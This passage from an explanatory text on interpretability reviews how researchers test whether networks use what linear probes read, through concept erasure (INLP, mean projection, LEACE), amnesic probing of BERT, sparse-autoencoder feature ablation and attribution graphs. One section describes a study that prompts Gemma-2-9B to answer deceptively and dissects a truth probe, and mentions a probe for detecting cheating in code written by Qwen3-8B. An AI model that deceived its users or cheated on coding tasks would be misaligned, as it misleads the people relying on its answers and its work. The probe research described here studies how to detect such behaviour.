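| Mean projection | 50% | 1.24 |
| LEACE | 50% | 0.76 |

Deleting the probe's direction barely changes the activation, because activations hardly vary along that direction. Jiang found an extreme case in Mamba-130M, a small pretrained language model. After fine-tuning on one task, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. We can learn almost nothing from such a result about whether the network uses the property.

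### Deleting one probe direction after another

In an older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a researcher trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until the probes perform at chance. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and noted that a single deletion is not enough, because new classifiers can often still recover the property.

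INLP can delete far more than necessary. In the two-number example, it deletes the directions $(1,10)$ and then $(10,-1)$, which leaves nothing of the activation, although deleting $\delta$ alone would have been enough.

Jiang compared single deletions with INLP in small networks trained on three tasks:

- *Parity*: say after each digit of a binary string whether the number of ones so far is odd.
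- *$S_3$*: track the order of three objects as they are swapped and rotated, with six possible answers.
- *Dyck-2*: give the current nesting depth in a string of brackets, with eleven possible answers.

The networks were transformers, two recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Each had four layers and activations with 128 numbers, and Jiang trained each design four times on every task.

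Probes refitted after the deletion regained their original accuracy in all 15 combinations of design and task. On Parity, for example, the probe on Mamba's last layer scored 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after it. In 58 of the 60 networks, the refitted probe was within two percentage points of the original. On Dyck-2, deleting one direction reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third, but the refitted probe lost no accuracy.

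On Parity and $S_3$, by contrast, Jiang reports that deleting one direction reduced the network's accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. That would normally suggest the networks do not need the information the probe found. INLP gave very different results. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions.

| Task and network | Directions deleted, of 128 | Refitted probe's accuracy | Above-chance accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
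|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Parity, GRU | 100 | 64.6% | 77.9% | 2.4% |
| $S_3$, transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| $S_3$, Mamba | 97 | 22.2% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| $S_3$, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% | 98.1% | 2.1% |
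| $S_3$, LSTM | 100 | 56.1% | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| $S_3$, GRU | 100 | 34.9% | 85.3% | 2.8% |

Chance accuracy is 50% on Parity and about 17% on $S_3$. In nine of the ten rows, the network lost 78% to 98% of its above-chance accuracy. Jiang concludes that the networks rely on these representations and that the earlier null results came from the method.

The size of the contrast is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives much larger single-direction drops on Parity, of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The refit results do not depend on which figures are right.

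Large drops are also likely here because most of these deletions were in the last layer, and the probes predicted the same label that the network has to output. Usually only a normalization step and a weighted sum come after that layer, so if no weighted sum can recover the label, the network will almost inevitably fail to predict it. These rows are therefore weak evidence about how a network uses a property in the middle of a longer computation.

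The LSTM on Parity fails Jiang's own test. After 100 deletions, a refitted probe still read parity with 85.9% accuracy, but the network had lost nearly all of its above-chance performance. Since parity was still readable, the loss occurred because the fixed output layer could no longer use the information that remained.

One Mamba network on Parity had the opposite result. INLP needed only 23 directions to bring a refitted probe down to 51.4%, and the network still solved the task as well as before. Jiang notes that this is the only case in which a completed erasure did not hurt performance. Because this was the last layer, the network must have computed its correct answers from the altered activations, so parity was evidently still there in a form that the linear probe missed.

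Dyck-2 gives better evidence about earlier layers, but INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every network, and deleting 100 random directions caused a loss of 31% to 64%. Jiang therefore also compared the methods at 32 directions. In the transformer's first layer, the loss was 83% with INLP and 4% with random directions. The results for the recurrent networks were less clear, because deleting random directions caused a loss of 28% in the LSTM and 14% in the GRU.

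INLP often left information behind in larger pretrained models. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, which have 768-dimensional activations, and allowed up to 256 deletions, but only 4 of 16 runs brought the probe down to chance. On Parity, the models lost 89% and 71% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with 1% and 2% when random directions were deleted, but refitted probes still averaged 64% and 54% accuracy. Jiang treats these losses as a lower bound on the loss from complete erasure, but that holds only if the deletions did no other damage.

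### How much of the damage is collateral

Random directions are a weak control for collateral damage. Deleting 96 random dimensions out of 128 leaves any fixed signal with about half its original length, which can easily be enough for a yes-or-no decision. INLP instead deletes directions related to the property, which may also carry other information the network needs. Jiang's controls for single directions matched both the number of directions deleted and their variance, but the controls for INLP matched only the number.

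A better comparison is with a method that erases the same property while deleting much less of the representation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, made this comparison by removing three grammatical properties from BERT: a word's role in the sentence (41 classes), its detailed part of speech (45) and its coarse part of speech (12). With all three methods, probe accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the most common class.

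INLP took 779, 765 and 240 projections to do so, although each activation has only 768 numbers. Mean projection and LEACE took 41, 45 and 12. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word afterwards, with results for an equal number of random projections in brackets. Its original accuracy was 94.1%.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the sentence | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
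| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Removing information about a word's role in the sentence lowered BERT's performance by 85 percentage points with INLP but only 7 with LEACE, although probes could recover about equally little of that information afterwards. Most of INLP's effect therefore came from removing other information. For the first two properties, random projections did even more damage than INLP, so the INLP results are no evidence that BERT uses those properties. Mean projection and LEACE did clearly more damage than random projections, so their results are evidence that it does.

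Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then added the correct labels for the removed property back to the activations. With mean projection or LEACE, accuracy rose to about 97% for all three properties. With INLP, it reached only 87% for the role in the sentence and 92% for detailed part of speech, so INLP had also removed other information that BERT uses.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues had found a similar pattern for gender in word vectors. One mean projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. Most of INLP's additional effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

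The choice of deletion method can also change the layer at which a property seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17.

These results don't refute Jiang's, because deleting random directions did almost no damage on Parity and $S_3$. But Jiang did not test mean projection or LEACE. For Parity, either method would have made the label linearly unreadable by deleting one direction instead of 66 to 100. The usual test fails because it deletes the wrong direction, not because it deletes only one.

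### Scoring an intervention for completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two scores for such interventions. *Completeness* measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity* measures how little it changes other properties. They estimate both with *validation probes*, which they train separately on unaltered activations.

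After a perfect removal, a validation probe should give all $K$ values of the property the same probability. If $\hat p$ is the probe's actual prediction, $u$ is the uniform distribution and TV is total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), then

$$\text{completeness}=1-\frac{K}{K-1}\,\text{TV}(\hat p,u).$$

For a two-valued property, this score is $1-2|p-\tfrac12|$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to one of the values. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 50%, the score is 1; at 90%, it is 0.2. Selectivity is $1-c$, where $c$ is the change in the probe's prediction for another property, as a fraction of the largest possible change. The intervention's *reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

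They tested six methods on subject–verb agreement in BERT. The target property was the subject's grammatical number, and the other property was the number of a different noun before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The table gives final-layer results for four of the methods, each at its most reliable setting. RLACE removes directions by training against an opposing classifier. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers to push an activation to the opposite class. FGSM does the same using the gradient of a non-linear probe.

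| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Remove the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverse the number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverse the number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, but their completeness differs by a factor of three. Canby and colleagues suspect that distribution shift causes the difference. AlterRep reverses the number in an activation, so the result resembles the activation of a real sentence, with "boys" instead of "boy". INLP removes number, and every English subject is either singular or plural, so the validation probes were not trained on anything like the activations INLP produces.

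In the two-number example, the two classes have identical distributions after mean projection, so no classifier can tell them apart. But the old probe, with weights $(1,10)$, still gives scores that vary across inputs with a standard deviation of about 1.39, and it keeps making confident predictions that are unrelated to the class. The completeness score is only about 0.55, even though the projection removed all the class information.

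Low completeness therefore doesn't prove that a property survived. A refit test would give the right answer here, because it trains a new probe on the altered activations. The old probe better indicates how a fixed later layer might react, since that layer can't adapt either.

High completeness also does not show that the activation is natural in other respects, only that the probe's prediction was reversed. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B. AlterRep reached a completeness of 0.95 and a selectivity of 0.65 on agreement sentences. They tested only methods that reverse a property, so their results do not show how well removal works in a model of that size.

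### Erasure can also mislead the later layers

Any erasure gives the later layers activations they do not normally receive, and repeated projection makes this worse. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection shortens the activation, and that the activation approaches zero as the number of projections grows.

Belrose and colleagues' largest experiment shows how much damage this source can cause. They erased part of speech from the input of every layer in seven language models. They had to fit the erasures in order, from the first layer onward, because each one changes later layers' activations. For comparison, they used spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also guarantees linear erasure but does not preserve the average activation or account for correlations between the numbers in an activation.

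In LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting a random subspace left it at 0.69. LEACE and SAL both prevent a linear probe from reading part of speech, so removing that linear information cannot explain why SAL raised the loss more.

LEACE has the same problem to a lesser degree. After LEACE, the Pythia models' loss ranged from 2.25 to 3.57 bits per byte. Three of the four models did worse than 2.66, the loss of a predictor that uses only word frequencies and ignores context. Losing information about part of speech cannot explain a loss that high, so some of the damage must come from activations that lead the later layers to wrong predictions, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

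### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE protects only against linear probes, while the MLPs in a network can compute non-linear functions. Suppose an activation is $h=(z,v)$, where $z=+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and $v$ is $+1$ for past tense and $-1$ for present. The two numbers agree on 75% of inputs. The average activation is then $(1,\,0.5)$ for plural subjects and $(-1,\,-0.5)$ for singular ones, so $\delta=(2,1)$. Mean projection and LEACE both delete this difference, and what remains depends only on $z-2v$:

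| Subject | Past tense | Present tense |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | $-1$ | $3$ |
| Singular | $-3$ | $1$ |

The average is 0 for both singular and plural subjects, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But each of the four combinations has its own value, so a small MLP could tell singular from plural perfectly. If the tense is known, even a linear probe can do this. Labelling every negative value "plural" would be right 75% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the loss that probes minimise in training, not the accuracy of every possible threshold.

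He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this kind of leftover information in real image embeddings, the activations a network produces to summarise an image. They applied LEACE to 85 pairs of facial attributes in four vision models. In all four, the erased attribute remained detectable among images that had the same value of the other attribute. The more strongly the two attributes were associated, the more the results of this test differed from those of an ordinary test over all images.

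He and colleagues erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which often goes with a collapsed lung, from embeddings of chest X-rays. Over all patients, predicting the tube from the erased embeddings was less accurate than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They therefore propose a version of LEACE that equalises the average embeddings of patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis group. They also warn that LEACE guarantees a linear probe will perform at chance on the data used to fit it, so that result is no evidence of success and a test that refits the probe needs new data.

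Non-linear traces may not always matter in practice. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) observes that linear projections seem to work well even when the later predictor is non-linear. Removing every trace is much harder. Belrose and colleagues, like Jiang, report that earlier attempts to block one kind of non-linear classifier did not protect against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking all of them without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store a property in encrypted form. So a network whose output stays the same after LEACE may still be using the property in a form that linear probes cannot read.

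## Does the network use what a probe can read?

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by erasing that property from its activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, which gave this kind of test its name, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased six properties of words from BERT, one at a time, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

### Six properties erased from BERT

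The six properties were a word's role in the sentence, its detailed and coarse parts of speech, the type of name it belongs to (most words belong to none), whether it begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. A linear probe could read all of them from BERT's last layer. The team erased each one with INLP, which deletes one set of probe directions after another. They stopped when a new probe scored within a percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, so the procedure included a refit test.

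They also ran the two controls that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues later repeated: deleting the same number of random directions and adding the correct labels back to the erased activations. For the second control, they retrained the output layer so it could use the labels.

BERT's original accuracy was 94%. The brackets show the score for always guessing the most common class.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | BERT after erasure | After random deletion | After adding labels back |
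|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the sentence | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

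Elazar and colleagues found that probes on BERT identify the start of a phrase more accurately than a word's role in the sentence. But erasing information about the role nearly destroyed BERT's performance, while erasing information about phrase starts did no harm. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from erasure (rank correlation 0.085, $p=0.87$). They conclude that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the network uses the information.

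The correlation is weak evidence for this. With only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of how readable a property is. The probe for names scores highest mostly because few words are names. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats the most common guess, the rank correlation with the damage is 0.77, which isn't significant either but suggests that erasing more readable properties does more damage. The two phrase-boundary properties are better evidence, because the probe clearly beats guessing on both and erasing them does no damage.

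The damage also has a pattern that general disruption would not explain. In a second set of experiments, the team hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, which lowered the intact model's accuracy to 57%. Erasing the coarse part of speech then cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners (words such as "the"), but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Deleting random directions instead left accuracy at 73% on conjunctions and 84% on determiners. Knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction leaves very few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. After the erasure, BERT proposed "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of".

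### What the doubts about erasure change

INLP can delete much more than the property it targets. The six properties rank in the same order by damage as by number of directions deleted, both when the word is visible and when it is hidden. We therefore can't conclude from these results that one property matters more to BERT than another, and Elazar and colleagues say they make no such claim.

The random control is also fragile. In the original experiment, it strongly supported the claim that the network uses detailed part of speech, since accuracy was 56.5% after random deletion and 12.3% after the erasure. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, INLP had to remove 180 more directions, which left almost nothing of the activation, and random deletion then did more damage than the erasure.

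BERT does seem to use part of speech, even when tested with gentler erasure. Mean projection and LEACE did less damage than INLP but clearly more than random deletion for the three properties that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues retested. The damage again fell mainly on function words. Both methods lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 percentage points and neither lowered it on verbs, although the percentages suggest that some word classes contained only a few examples. How much BERT uses each property remains unclear, because even with LEACE, accuracy fell more for properties that had more directions deleted (45, 41 and 12). A property with more classes takes more directions to erase and may also carry more information about the word, so it is hard to tell whether a larger drop comes from deleting more directions or from BERT relying more on the property.

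Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data for phrase boundaries, so nobody has repeated that test with a method that deletes less. But deleting too much would normally add damage, and the test found none. The study's finding that BERT's last layer can do without linear information about phrase boundaries is therefore the one least affected by the criticism of INLP.

The finding is still narrow. When the word is visible, the last layer mainly has to reproduce a word that BERT has already seen. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, erasing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries in that case. Earlier layers may also have used the information already, or the last layer may use it in a non-linear form.

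Better tools reduce these ambiguities but don't remove them. Canby and colleagues found that every intervention they tested involved a trade-off between changing the target property completely and leaving other properties alone.

### A truth probe split into features

Amnesic probing treats everything a probe reads as a single unit. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction affect the output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, to respond deceptively with "True" or "False" to factual statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. As their probe, they used a direction that earlier researchers had found for distinguishing true statements from false ones. Its AUROC at layer 20 was 0.98.

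A sparse autoencoder then rewrote the activation as a sum of learned directions, or *features*, of which it had 16,384. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$, the probe's score is approximately

$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

The team ranked the features first by the size of $w\cdot d_i$, the weight that the probe gives to each feature. They then ranked them by the average gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in $f_i$. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200. Two random lists of 100 would share less than one feature on average, so the rankings are related, but only weakly.

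To ablate a set of features, the team subtracted their contributions $f_id_i$ from the residual stream. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed the answer for 6% of statements, and removing random features changed it for 1%. Removing the probe-only features moved the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

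Several checks indicate that the model still worked normally in most respects. Every answer was still "True" or "False". Removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and the model's probabilities for the next word changed little (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.11).

These checks rule out a general breakdown, but not spoofing. Subtracting a feature's whole contribution is zero ablation, so it also removes any constant part and can push every answer in the same direction. In the test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features are causal, but the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so changing both answers at the same rate would have given about 80 and 10. The size of the effect also depended on how many shared features were removed.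 It peaked at 31% with 96 and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features push the answer the other way.

### What the selection of features explains

The shared features were selected partly because the output is sensitive to them, and the probe-only features partly because it is not, so some difference between the two sets is built in. Further tests by Tiwari and colleagues help show how much. Each set in the table has 16 features, and the last row shows the effect of removing the probe's entire direction from the activation.

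| Features removed | How the team chose them | Answers changed | Change in probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Randomly | 0.8% | 0% |
| Most sensitive | Output gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Largest probe weights | Probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Shared | Probe and output gradient | 12.1% | 5% |
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | Probe and feature activations | 17.6% | 40% |
| Whole probe direction | Probe | 18.1% | – |

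The features with the highest gradients had little effect when ablated, so the result for the shared features does not follow just from how they were selected. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a feature, but removing a nearly inactive feature has little effect even when that sensitivity is high.

Removing the features that contribute most to the probe's score changed more answers than removing the shared set, and had nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction. The team chose these features without looking at the model's output, so in this model a good part of what the probe reads affects the answer. The mismatch is mainly between the size of a feature's weight in the probe and the feature's effect on the output. Tiwari and colleagues draw the same distinction in their conclusion, although their title suggests a broader one.

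The gap between the sets narrowed when the team ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. The shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The random control is also a weak comparison, because a sparse autoencoder keeps most features inactive on any given input. Removing 16 random features therefore usually removes almost nothing.

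It can be unclear which features a probe reads. The team also trained logistic regression probes, the usual kind, with different penalties on large weights. All had training accuracies of at least 98%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed greatly with the penalty. Only 7% of the features in the combined lists for no penalty and the strongest penalty appeared in both. This is the same problem as the idle copy in the "is"/"are" network, but on a larger scale, because many different weightings predict the property equally well.

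The autoencoder can also miss the probe's signal. In a second experiment, the team examined a probe that detects cheating in computer code written by the model Qwen3-8B. The autoencoder's version of the activation preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of the probe's predictions on that version but almost none on the real activation. Researchers who didn't compare the two could easily mistake a failure of the autoencoder for a fact about the network.

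### One graph for the probe and one for the next word

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe with the network's output across many layers at once. It uses attribution graphs, which trace how features in different layers contribute to one chosen number. That number is usually the score of the next word, but in *concept-targeted attribution* it is the probe's score.

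The team built both graphs for the same prompts. They approximated the model's MLPs with sparse features and kept the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect on the chosen number. They then ablated three sets of features: those only in the probe's graph, those only in the output's graph, and those in both. Each cell in the table shows the change in the probe's score for Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, how often the most likely next word changed.

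| Concept | Original probe score | Only probe's graph removed | Only output's graph removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2 (0%) | −0.7 (100%) | −66.0 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4 (0%) | +0.4 (100%) | −27.7 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1 (0%) | +0.5 (92%) | +10.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0 (25%) | 0.0 (100%) | −38.9 (67%) |

For toxicity and sentiment, removing the features the probe relied on greatly changed its score but never changed the next word. Removing the features the output relied on changed the next word but had little effect on the probe's score. Reasoning showed the same pattern with the sign inverted, because the probe gave all the test prompts negative scores.

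Truthfulness is the exception. Removing the shared features lowered the score by 93% and changed the next word in two thirds of cases, while removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the score by less than a third and changed the next word in a quarter of cases. Palit and colleagues infer that the model represents truthfulness partly with the features it uses to choose words.

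Much of the contrast between the two exclusive sets follows from their definition. A feature is in the first set because it contributes to the probe's score and is not among the main contributors to the next word. If the graphs are accurate, removing it should lower the score and leave the next word unchanged. The ablations are a useful test of that accuracy because the graphs rely on a linear approximation of the model. They are weaker evidence that the model keeps concepts and word choice separate. Part of the result is also certain in advance if the output's graph includes features in layers after the probe, since those features can't affect the probe's score.

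The overlap between the graphs is large, and it doesn't follow from the definition. By the team's approximate counts, 46% to 60% of the features in the probe's graph are also in the output's graph, depending on the concept. Removing these shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the exclusive ones. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the two graphs are causally "non-overlapping". The truthfulness result shows that the method can find dependence when there is some.

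Palit and colleagues do not report ablating random features for comparison. The sets found only in the output's graph contained about 300 to 540 features, and removing that many active features might change the next word regardless of what those features do. The probe score barely changed, which is some evidence against general damage, at least in the layers before the probe.

The results for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B follow the same general pattern, with two complications. The truthfulness probe was barely better than chance (55%), and its graph had only about 11 features of its own, so removing them had no measurable effect. For sentiment, removing the probe's own features moved the score from −0.47 to +2.40. An ablation that only deleted the signal would bring the score close to zero, but this one produced a strong signal of the opposite sign.

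An unchanged next word also doesn't mean the model never uses the concept. In one of the paper's examples, a report quotes a toxic remark and the model predicts the neutral word "removed", but information about toxicity might still affect what the model writes several words later. In the experiment with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, by contrast, the answer was a judgement of truth, so the test measured the output most likely to depend on information about truth.

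A null result is even less informative if the probe has found very little. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes on one language model to predict whether its answer to a reasoning problem was right, then applied them to other models. The probes averaged 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the most common outcome. Erasing the directions the probes used changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. Usama and Chang conclude that models share this information but hardly use it. However, a probe that beats guessing by three points may have found little to erase, and producing an answer does not obviously require information about whether it is right.

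### When ablation hurts and a probe finds nothing

Ablating a component can also ruin a model even when a probe can learn almost nothing from that component. The simplest cause is that the component hardly varies. For example, setting the massive activations in Llama 2 to zero ruins the model, but replacing them with their means does little harm, so mean ablation agrees with the probe.

Mean ablation doesn't help when the component carries noise that the network has to subtract, like $x_2$ in the earlier network that computes its label as $x_1-x_2$. That network fails without $x_2$, but even a perfect decoder couldn't predict the label better than chance from $x_2$ alone. A probe trained on both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would read the label easily.

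A third cause is a non-linear code. Suppose one activation stores two independent properties, $a$ and $b$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, at different scales:

$$h=a+0.1\,b.$$

The four possible values are $-1.1$, $-0.9$, $0.9$ and $1.1$. The sign of $h$ gives $a$, so a linear probe reads it perfectly. The network has to work out $a$ and subtract it to get $b$. A logistic regression probe for $b$ puts its threshold at zero and is right half the time, which is chance. Setting $h$ to its mean deletes both properties, so an ablation would correctly show that the network needs this activation to recover $b$.

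*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code of this kind in trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Networks with 48 to 1,024 numbers in their memory vector all learned to do this with at least 95% accuracy.

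The team first used a version of DAS to look for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. If position 3 has its own subspace, copying that part of the vector from another sequence should change only the third symbol. They then looked for subspaces that store pairs of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they noticed that the smallest networks let in each symbol less strongly than the one before, so they tested whether the networks encode each position by scale. To test this, they replaced a symbol by subtracting its vector at the scale for its position and adding the new symbol's vector at the same scale.

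| Size of memory vector | Swap one position's subspace | Swap subspaces for pairs | Edit by scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, linear swaps almost never worked, but edits by scale usually did. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation, because the symbols lie in layers of different scale and every direction cuts through several layers. The linear search probably didn't fail just because the networks were small, since it succeeded in equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence.

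The experiment showed that a network can learn to store information outside separate linear subspaces, but it tested linear interventions, not linear probes, so it doesn't measure how badly a probe would do. A probe might still read some of the symbols, especially those stored at the largest scale, as it reads $a$ in the example above. The larger networks, which had room to do so, stored each position in a separate subspace, so the problem may be rarer in networks with spare capacity.

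A component can also control where information goes without containing that information. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name movers rely on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. If the signal encodes only position, it is the same for Mary and John, so a probe could not recover the name from it. Removing the signal would still make the model choose the wrong name. A probe for position would succeed, so the network uses readable information, but the researcher has probed for the wrong property.

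*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similar result for adding a signal instead of removing one. A *function vector* is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without them. Adding it to the model's activations on a new prompt can make the model do the task, such as giving a word's opposite. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared this steering with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output weights to activations in earlier layers. Nadaf counted the lens as successful if the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring words for more than 10% of examples.

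In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked but the lens failed at every layer. The opposite happened in only three. A small MLP trained to read the answer succeeded in five of those ten cases. Nadaf concludes that the information was there in a non-linear form, but a trained linear probe might have been enough, since an MLP can do whatever a linear probe can and the lens is not a trained probe.

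In the other five cases, none of the methods Nadaf tried could read the answer. The vector probably specifies which task to do, and later layers then compute the answer. For example, an instruction to name a country's capital can change the answer to "Paris" without containing any information about Paris. Nadaf also applied the lens to prompts that had neither examples nor the vector, where the model may never have begun the task. When Nadaf applied the output weights directly to the vectors, even those that worked more than 90% of the time gave an incoherent list of words.

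## Do probes and ablations point to the same layer?

To find the depth at which a network handles a property, researchers often fit a probe after every layer and plot its accuracy, then ablate something at every layer and plot the damage. The two curves can peak at different layers, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. The probe's curve shows where a weighted sum can recover the property, and the ablation's curve shows where the output is sensitive to the change.

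### A property written at layer 1 and read at layer 3

Suppose a five-layer network judges whether a subject and its verb agree. Let $z$ be $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and let $v$ be the same for the verb. All four combinations are equally common. The starting vector already contains $v$. Layer 1 writes $z$ into an empty coordinate of the stream, and layer 3 reads both numbers and writes

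$$q=|z+v|-1$$

into another. This is $+1$ if subject and verb agree and $-1$ if they do not, and the sign of $q$ is the network's answer. If $q$ is zero, the network guesses. Layers 2, 4 and 5 do other work.

At each depth, a researcher can set the coordinate that holds $z$ to its mean, 0, or replace the layer's whole output with that output's mean. If layer 3 receives $z=0$, then $q=|v|-1=0$.

| Layer | Probe for $z$ after the layer | Network's accuracy with $z$ deleted after the layer | Network's accuracy with the layer's output ablated |
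|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probe can still read $z$ after layer 5, although no layer after layer 3 uses it. Deleting $z$ from the stream affects the model's output only if it is done before layer 3 reads it. Ablating whole layers affects the output at layer 1, which writes $z$, and at layer 3, which reads it. But a probe fitted to layer 3's output alone would perform at chance, because layer 3 doesn't write $z$.

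When a trained network's probe curve is nearly flat, noise or a late layer that amplifies the property determines where it peaks. The ablation curve depends on how many layers follow the ablation, as well as on where layers read the property. An early ablation leaves more layers that can spread the disturbance or compensate for it through self-repair.

### Grammatical number in GPT-2

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 that compute whether a noun is singular or plural. For each attention block and each MLP, they trained an on/off mask over its neurons with the model's weights frozen. The training favoured small sets of neurons whose combined output was similar for two nouns if both were singular or both plural, and different otherwise. They then switched off the selected neurons and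 measured how often the model still gave the correct verb, "is" or "are", the higher probability. As a control, they switched off as many randomly chosen neurons from the rest of the block.

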